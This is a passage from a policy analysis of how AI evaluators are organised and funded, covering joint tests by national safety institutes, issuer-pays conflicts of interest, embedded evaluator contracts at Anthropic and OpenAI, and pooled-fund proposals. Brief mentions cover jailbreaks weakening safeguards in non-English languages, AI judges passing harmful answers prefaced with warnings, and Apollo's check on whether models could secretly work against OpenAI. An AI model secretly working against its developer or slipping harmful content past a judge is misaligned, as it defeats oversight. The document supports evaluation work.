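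The network does not appear to have gained a common budget or a permanent secretariat since then. Outsiders have proposed creating a secretariat. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compared one that rotates between countries with one that stays in one place. Rotation would let each host bring its own speciality, but the network might lose its institutional memory. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested permanent posts for the most developed institutes, probably those of the UK and the US.

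In December 2025 the network took its present name, dropping the word "safety" to reflect a "re-focus" of its priorities, and made the UK its coordinator (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). A coordinator can arrange meetings and edit guidance, but without a common budget it can't buy computing for a member that has none. So what each institute can do in a joint test depends largely on what its own government pays for.

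### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. All were mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to judge whether particular models were safe.

| Exercise | Models | Test material | Leads named in the exercise's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts across ten languages, and two cybersecurity benchmarks | Singapore, Japan, UK |
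| AI agents, July 2025 | Four unnamed models, two for each half of the exercise | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 cybersecurity tasks | Singapore, UK |

In the pilot, the three leads ran the same school mathematics benchmark on the same model, and Singapore got a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and traced the differences to how their programs read the model's answers and how long they let it reason, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the teams deliberately used different instructions, and the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

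For the second exercise, Singapore ran the language tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and wrote the guide for the human reviewers. An AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, then each institute's staff reviewed answers in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The UK ran the cybersecurity tests, including a benchmark France had built, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

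*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. It often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

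The third exercise tested AI agents, and Singapore led the half that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

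The UK led the cybersecurity half, and the UK, Australia and the European AI Office ran the models. Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools did not significantly affect their success. Ten attempts at each task gave results hardly more certain than five, which is useful for an institute with little computing power to know.

### Who did what

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code each institute's role in each exercise. Nine institutes took part in all three exercises and the US took part in the first two, which gives 29 records. The researchers recorded whether each institute led the design, added something new to it, such as tasks or measures, or worked only on language and analysis. They recorded separately whether it ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or had no documented model runs. Three researchers coded the cases independently and settled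 disagreements by discussion.

| Institute | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| US | Led and ran models | Language work or analysis only | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Language work or analysis only |
| Australia | Not documented | Added new parts and ran models | Added new parts and ran models |
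| France | Not documented | Added new parts | Added new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Language work or analysis only | Added new parts and ran models |
| European AI Office | Not documented | Language work or analysis only | Ran models and helped with analysis |
| Kenya | Not documented | Language work or analysis only | Added new parts |
| Canada | Not documented | Language work or analysis only | Language work or analysis only |

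In every exercise, the institutes that the study coded as leads also ran models. This may be because an institute can become the lead by offering to do most of the work. The differences among the other members are more informative. The European AI Office is the study's example of a member that ran tests without designing them, in its case cybersecurity tests.

Kenya did the reverse. In the second exercise it reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third it also wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, on subjects including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they needed. Singapore ran these tasks on Moonshot and scored them under the common rules. Of the four non-lead institutes that added something new to the third exercise, only Kenya has no documented model runs.

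There is no documentation of Canada running the models either. It translated prompts, reviewed answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise, and did similar work on Farsi in the third. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain who ran the models.

The second exercise also shows why control of the framework matters. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016. They advised the network to take local law and culture into account next time. An institute with authority over the framework could have changed the prompt before the test.

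### What the study can't settle

Something marked "not documented" may still have happened. A report may describe the leads' work in more detail than everyone else's, and the pilot report names only its leads. Seven of the 29 records therefore do not show what the institute did, which leaves 22 with a role to compare.

The documents also cannot show whether an institute wanted a different role. Canada and Kenya may each have chosen to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to interview participants.

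Public accounts of Japan's role also differ. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a lead of the third exercise, alongside the UK and Singapore. Adan and colleagues code Japan as a contributor with no documented model runs. If the Australian account is right, either Japan is an exception to the rule that the leads ran the models, or it ran models that the exercise's report doesn't mention.

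In the third exercise, AI judges' scores disagreed with people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the scoring tools, but accept that the records can't show this caused the errors.

The second exercise gives reason to doubt that it did. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan co-led the exercise and ran tests of its own. Kiswahili was not among the six languages where disagreement exceeded 5%, although Kenya had even less say then than it did later. The two exercises used different tasks and judges, so this comparison is also weak evidence. A simpler explanation for the third exercise is that AI models handle some languages badly, especially when they must follow an agent through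 many steps. Giving Kenya more authority would not have fixed that, but it might have led someone to check the judge in Kiswahili sooner.

### Can project money support standing evaluation?

Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. They argue that project funding is poorly suited to independent evaluation, because evaluators need to test new versions of a model, keep their expertise and learn over several years how people use AI locally. Evaluators may lose staff and computing resources when a project ends.

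All 12 projects ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark covering 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of money or computing credits. None of the 12 documented having all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing. The study recommends long-term funding for institutions and renewable, multi-year access to models and computing for evaluators.

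The argument is convincing about continuity, but it doesn't show that every evaluator needs a large computing budget. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a Hewlett Foundation grant for a speech recognition study that took about 20 hours of high-end graphics processor time. Adan and colleagues rated Sunbird's independence as high because it controlled both the study's design and its resources. They consider a grant to be under the evaluator's control while it lasts, whereas a technology company can withdraw free computing credits. The distinction is fair during a project, but Sunbird still needs new money when the grant ends.

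Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their study's broader claim, that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence, is partly true by definition. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so an evaluator that can't run them could hardly score high.

Joint testing also lacks continuity. When Adan and colleagues checked in October 2026, they found no joint exercise after July 2025. The network finished its guidance in the meantime, but a country that relied on joint exercises to test new models would have waited more than a year.

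### The case for letting a few institutes run the tests

Dividing the work unequally can be efficient. Singapore already had a platform and the UK had experience with cybersecurity tests, while other members could supply languages that neither covered well. The network reported that agreeing on a common setup before the cybersecurity tests in the second exercise saved time on reviewing the results. Requiring ten institutes to run everything would bring back the duplication the network was supposed to reduce.

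How much work it saves to have one institute run a shared test depends on the test. In the second exercise, a full set of prompts had 699 questions per language, so two models produced about 1,400 answers in each language. Generating those answers takes little work compared with reading them, which the institutes already did themselves, so letting each institute run its own language would have added little. The cybersecurity half involved over 130,000 prompts, so it made much more sense for one institute to run it.

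The pilot is the best evidence against relying on a single institute. If Singapore had run the mathematics test alone, the network might have published a score more than six points too low. The teams found the error because three of them had run the same test. In the second exercise, one institute ran everything and Japan and Australia repeated part of it as a check, which was a reasonable compromise.

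Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and to have direct access to models and computing. This would give Kenya, for example, real control over how to define fraud. But separate leads could adopt different scoring rules, which would make the results harder to compare. Some of their other proposals would have much smaller drawbacks, including checking automated judges in every language and letting participants publish separately and reuse the tests.

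Some reuse is already possible because the datasets from the second exercise's language tests are public, Moonshot is open-source, and both models have open weights. Kenya could repeat those tests in Kiswahili without asking Singapore if it had the staff and computing. More resources would therefore give Kenya some independence even if the network's rules stayed the same, though it would still be using the harm categories and scoring criteria it was given.

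## When a developer pays its own evaluator

Unlike public institutes, which governments fund, many private evaluators depend on money from the companies whose models they test. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. The name comes from credit rating, where the companies and banks that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's to rate those bonds.

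The argument against this arrangement in AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The evaluator wants the developer to hire it again.
3. Outsiders can't easily tell a careful evaluation from a lenient one.
4. Findings therefore drift towards leniency, even if nobody lies.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true. An evaluator with no hope of further work from the developer gains nothing by being lenient, and outsiders would soon catch a lenient evaluator if they could repeat its tests.

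### The record in finance

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging issuers instead. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Shared AI tests have the same free-rider problem. Charging issuers solves it, because the issuer needs the rating and can't rely on someone else to pay for it.

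The change also let economists measure the effect of payment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but S&P waited until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings over these years. Moody's gave higher ratings while S&P was still charging investors. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P became more generous only with bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, as the argument predicts.

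Kalkar and colleagues blame the issuer-pays model for the failures before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that was refused a top rating by one agency could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The payment model can't explain all of this, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall, and an agency that charged investors might have made the same mistake.

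Financial auditing fits the argument less well. Companies pay their auditors, but since 2002 US law has required a committee of independent directors to choose a listed company's auditor, which takes the choice away from the managers who prepare the accounts. Auditors do want repeat work. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25m for auditing the energy company Enron and $27m for other services, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

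Outsiders also struggle to judge audits. The US regulator that inspects auditors reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but investors could not have known which audits were weak.

Even so, researchers have had trouble showing that fees make auditors more lenient. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. The researchers thought that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

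The argument therefore looks strong for ratings and doubtful for ordinary audits. Liability may explain part of the difference. Investors can sue auditors, while rating agencies long defended their ratings in US courts as opinions protected by free speech. AI evaluators are probably more like rating agencies, because there is no established way to sue them over a careless report.

### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

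On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access comparable to that of a developer's own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Both companies expect to invest at least $1bn in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

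Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and will pay for the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to help large firms use Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture could lose consulting work as well as evaluation fees. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it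 the same conflict if it evaluates OpenAI. NPR reported that the press releases on the evaluation deal did not address the conflict.

US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for a broader rule, under which embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. They also opposed developer ownership of evaluators and any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business.

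Once a model is public, outsiders can check a test of its hacking skills by repeating it, though perhaps with different safeguards in place. They cannot repeat an inspection of training records or a conversation with an engineer. Deeper access therefore makes an evaluation more useful but harder to check, so the third premise is strongest for embedded evaluators. Accenture's work is too recent to show whether its findings will be lenient.

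### Is a good reputation worth more than one client?

Defenders of issuer-pays reply that an evaluator's business depends on its credibility, so going easy on one client would put the whole business at risk. A simple model with invented numbers shows when this deterrent works. An evaluator has several clients, each worth the same amount. A harsh report has a 30% chance of losing the client it criticises. A lenient report loses no clients unless outsiders expose it, in which case every client leaves.

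An evaluator with six clients loses an average of 0.3 clients if it writes the harsh report. If it writes the lenient one, its expected loss is six clients times the chance of exposure. It therefore loses fewer clients on average by being lenient if the chance of exposure is below 5% (0.3 divided by six).

| Number of clients | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
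| 3 | 10% |
| 6 | 5% |

An evaluator with one dominant client is much more tempted to be lenient than one that works for six developers equally. This is an argument for shared evaluators, even when developers pay them. But it depends on outsiders having some chance of discovering the leniency, and on clients caring if that happens.

Arthur Andersen's collapse fits the model. After its conviction for obstructing the Enron investigation, it gave up auditing listed companies and lost nearly all its business, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. The model doesn't fit Moody's and S&P, which paid about $864m and $1.375bn to settle government claims over ratings they issued before the 2008 financial crisis and are still the two largest rating agencies. Issuers still needed ratings and had few other places to get them.

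Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers also have few alternatives and might keep hiring an evaluator whose reputation had suffered. A developer that wanted an easy report might even prefer such an evaluator. Reputation offers some protection, but the record of the credit rating agencies suggests that it works poorly in a market with few firms.

### The right to publish

An evaluator that can publish without permission can at least stop a client from suppressing unfavorable findings. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

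On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to share evidence that it can't make public, because criminals could use some of it and competitors would like the rest. Anthropic has three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
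| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions | None |
| Highest | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

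This is a strong right for an evaluator. Anthropic could still require METR to remove a detail that readers need, but METR could tell readers about the removal. METR has some practice at this from an earlier review of Anthropic's assessment of risks from automated research. For that review, it read a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one, received answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

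The levels create a new incentive. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. That prospect gives SecureBio a reason to want the review to go smoothly, even if it isn't paid. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by publishing the conditions for moving up a level before an evaluator starts work.

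Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The physical setup is similar, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, so its value depends partly on whether Anthropic continues it after an embarrassing report.

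### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

Disclosure might let readers judge how far to trust an evaluator whose independence is imperfect. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets out minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. It has five main parts:

- Access: the evaluator can examine enough of the system to support its conclusions.
- Resources: the evaluator has enough time, computing and other support for the work.
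- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator chooses its methods and reaches its own conclusions.
- Transparency: the evaluator reports the conditions of the work and any conflicts of interest.
- Recusal: people who own shares in a developer do not evaluate it.

Kalkar and colleagues endorse a recusal rule from Forum chair Conrad Stosz and his co-authors. The rule covers anyone who directly holds equity in the developer or whose immediate family member does. It is easy to state and check, unlike a rule about friendships or shared opinions.

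When an evaluator discloses the limits of its work, readers can give the results less weight, as with SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. SecureBio got four, according to its disclosure, as reported by NPR.

But the disclosure did not give SecureBio another 16 days. AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that adopts it can't make a developer follow it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The Forum's members could have more influence if they all refused to work on such short notice. This would make the Forum more like a trade union than a standards body, and a developer could still use an evaluator outside it.

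### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, the hard mathematics test whose scores rose quickly after its launch, shows why disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI commissioned it from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch announced the test in November 2024 but named OpenAI as the funder only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%.

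Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the test, and several later said they had not known that OpenAI would get privileged access. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch withheld some solutions for checking. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

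The contract kept two facts confidential. Contributors needed to know about OpenAI's involvement before they wrote questions, so even a disclosure at the November launch would have come too late for them. Readers of the December score needed to know that OpenAI had seen most of the test. The disclosure came on the day of the score, in time for these readers, but only in a revised research paper.

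Even with full disclosure, readers could not have checked OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems. Only withholding the solutions or the questions from OpenAI could have protected the test against such training. For a shared benchmark, that protection matters more than knowing who the funder is, because a developer that has seen the questions has an advantage over every other company that takes the test.

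But the case gives little support to the idea that payment leads to leniency. Leading models did very badly on the test at first, so Epoch had not written an easy one for its client. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had reported in December. Epoch was therefore willing to publish a result its client would not have liked. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because its earlier result came from a different version of the model that used more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed.

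### Dependence without payment

METR refuses developers' money, so the first half of the issuer-pays argument doesn't apply to it, but the second half does because it still needs developers to invite it back. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". METR also disclosed that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with developers' staff.

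This dependence predates embedded evaluation. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, OpenAI decided how much the evaluator could find out. The evaluator could not test the final version or fine-tune the model. It was honest about these limits, warning that it could not reliably judge the model's most worrying abilities without doing both, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

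METR investigated the Hugging Face incident for its August 2026 report under more generous but still limited terms. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor, and METR accepted no payment, according to CNBC (2026). The investigators at first had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

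A paid firm with the same six days would have faced the same problem, so payment was not the main limit. More money might have let METR send more people, but only OpenAI could give them access or more time. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessments also leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deep their work should go.

Refusing payment is still worthwhile. Because donors fund METR, it can turn down bad terms without losing the money for its salaries. But critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

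### OpenAI's four contracts

In November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, the short engagements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce whose confidentiality rules already limit what the evaluators can share. The four have quite different tasks:

| Evaluator | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports. OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
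| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within agreed limits. A second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI and Transluce intend an eight-week follow-up in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

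OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Critics also argued that the contracts give evaluators far less than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

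Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask to add others. If anyone else approaches the team, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern might reasonably decide that approaching Apollo is too risky. As a useful protection, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said.

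As thezvi points out, none of the four tasks in the contracts is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This gap matters more than the Slack issue. An evaluator could do excellent work on every question in the table without finding out whether managers had ignored a rule before releasing a model.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, or how much. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI's general policy has been to compensate outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and never to tie payment to their results. That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but the hope of another contract could still influence an evaluator. Goodfire may have had a larger incentive, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5bn. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but the prospect of such a sale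 would matter far more to an evaluator's owners than any fee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, citing its rules on sensitive information. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, according to thezvi. Two of them said they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators instead. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

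OpenAI disputed that account, saying it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it announced them the following month. Balesni later said that during his last week he watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more.

Both sides have an interest in how outsiders see the dismissals, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be right, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Clear written permission to speak to evaluators would protect employees in that position. The approved list in Apollo's agreement protects the people on it in this way, but it probably makes everyone else more cautious.

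### Do separate contracts help shared bodies?

The new contracts could supply shared bodies with better methods. In October 2026, after testing Anthropic's monitoring software, METR ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, according to METR's list of updates. METR could apply what it had learned at one company to the other, and sharing lessons this way is much of a consortium's purpose. Accenture's agreement is also not exclusive, and the firm will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

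Each of these contracts may be worth doing, but they take up the time of people who are also needed for shared projects, such as writing a common test. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of them. Apollo's team at OpenAI will be busy there for months. SecureBio, which built the virology test that many companies can use, is now reviewing a report for one company.

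Funding is even more lopsided. Anthropic's $1bn over five years averages $200m a year, more than twice AISI's budget and about 67 times the Frontier Model Forum's latest annual revenue. Accenture expects to spend the same amount. Some of this money will train new evaluators, who may later work elsewhere. Some will probably be spent on hiring experienced ones, and a consortium with a few million dollars a year will have trouble matching their salaries.

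When developers pay their own evaluators, shared consortia are more likely to lose attention and experienced staff than dues, because a developer that can buy a tailored assessment has less need of a common one. There is no sign yet that developers have cut their dues to pay for these contracts. The contracts could offset some of the loss of attention and staff by letting evaluators give their test code and methods to a shared body when the work ends, with only the developer's confidential data removed.

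## Pooled funds that separate the payer from the evaluator

Although Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, it has said that the money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund collects money from several payers, and an administrator whom no single payer controls decides how to spend it. For AI evaluation, it would work roughly like this:

1. Each developer pays a fee under a published rule before any evaluation begins.
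2. The administrator chooses a qualified evaluator. The developer can object to a conflict of interest but can't pick a replacement.
3. The evaluator tests the model and reports its findings.
4. The administrator pays for the agreed work, whatever the evaluator found.

With a pooled fund, the developer still pays for the evaluation, but a lenient report no longer helps the evaluator win its next contract. That incentive is the main reason to distrust issuer-pays arrangements, in which the developer hires its own evaluator. Pooling doesn't make careless work easier to notice, so a fund also needs a way to check its evaluators.

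The best evidence for this design comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians recheck some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal, and the factories responded by polluting less.

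The trial changed several things at once, including adding a bonus for accuracy in the second year, so it can't isolate the effect of the pooled money. Rechecking a chimney is also much easier than rechecking an interview with an engineer. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on alternatives to developer payment limited and don't yet recommend any. They think payment by regulators or insurers deserves particular attention, since insurers have a strong financial reason to want accurate assessments.

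### Five models from other industries

Kalkar and colleagues draw lessons for AI from five existing arrangements. Most of the effects the table lists for a payer leaving are inferred from each body's funding rules.

| Model | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Who assigns the work? | If a payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), US | Listed companies and broker-dealers | Yes, by law | The PCAOB picks which audits to inspect, but companies still hire their own auditors | The remaining companies cover its share |
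| Skilled-person reviews, UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The firm under review | Yes, once the FCA requires a review | The FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer | Other firms lose nothing, because there is no pool |
| Oversight Board, Meta | Meta, through a trust | No, but Meta can't take back what it has put in | The Board chooses its cases | The Board can continue until the trust runs out |
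| International Accord, garment industry | Clothing brands that sign | Only for brands that have signed | The Accord's secretariat and country programmes | Other brands pay more or the programmes shrink |
| Health Effects Institute, air pollution research | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | No | An independent research committee | The institute has to replace the money or do less |

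None of the five does everything a pooled fund for AI would have to do. The PCAOB, the US regulator that inspects auditors, has the most secure income, because it can take legal action against companies that don't pay. But that money funds inspections of auditors, not the audits themselves. Copying it would give AI something like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but developers could still choose and pay their evaluators.

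The FCA's way of assigning reviewers comes closer to separating the payer from the evaluator. It can order an independent review of a bank, appoint the reviewer and make the bank pay. It can also let the bank appoint the reviewer, which partly restores the payer's influence over the evaluator. Each bank pays for its own review, so there is no pooled fund for building shared tests.

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta funds the board through a trust, which began with $130m for six years, or about $22m a year. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' agreement. This protects members from dismissal over an unwelcome decision, but Meta is still the only payer and has to keep topping up the trust. If several AI developers paid into a similar trust, it would depend less on any one of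 them.

The International Accord shows how a voluntary arrangement can still bind its members. It grew out of an agreement that brands and trade unions signed after the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013. Unions could take brands that signed the agreement to binding arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3m to settle such a case. AI developers could sign a similar contract without waiting for a law.

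The Health Effects Institute's most useful feature is that one committee chooses the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. An AI fund could likewise have one group choose an evaluator and another review its work.

### Two proposals for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund that developers could start voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think an outside administrator would also ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money.

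They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10m to $50m per company, about what a large American company pays its financial auditor. Six companies would raise $60m to $300m a year, compared with AISI's budget of about $86m. But capital spending is an awkward measure, because a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may have little capital spending, even if it trains the most dangerous models.

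The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would need a record of red teaming and good internal security. Each assessor would rotate to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. These rules are sensible, but the precedent for the independent administrator is less reassuring. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian had announced its own closure more than two months before they published the proposal.

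Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory. One body would decide which evaluators qualify as IVOs, the independent verification organisations that several US laws and bills now describe. A separately governed fund administrator within that body would collect the fees, and a committee of fixed-term members would oversee assignments. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. All four authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they or their employers could benefit from such a fund.

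The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | The planned evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, responses to incidents, and retesting after a developer fixes a fault |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for training, proficiency tests and reusable methods |
| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing combined findings |
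| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews |

The reserve would serve the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto a second test. The methods account matters most to shared consortia, because everyone could use its results on equal terms and no covered developer could benefit without contributing.

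Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan and a price. The administrator would first judge whether each plan was technically adequate, then compare the prices of the adequate ones. It would pay the winner at agreed stages, such as finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment.

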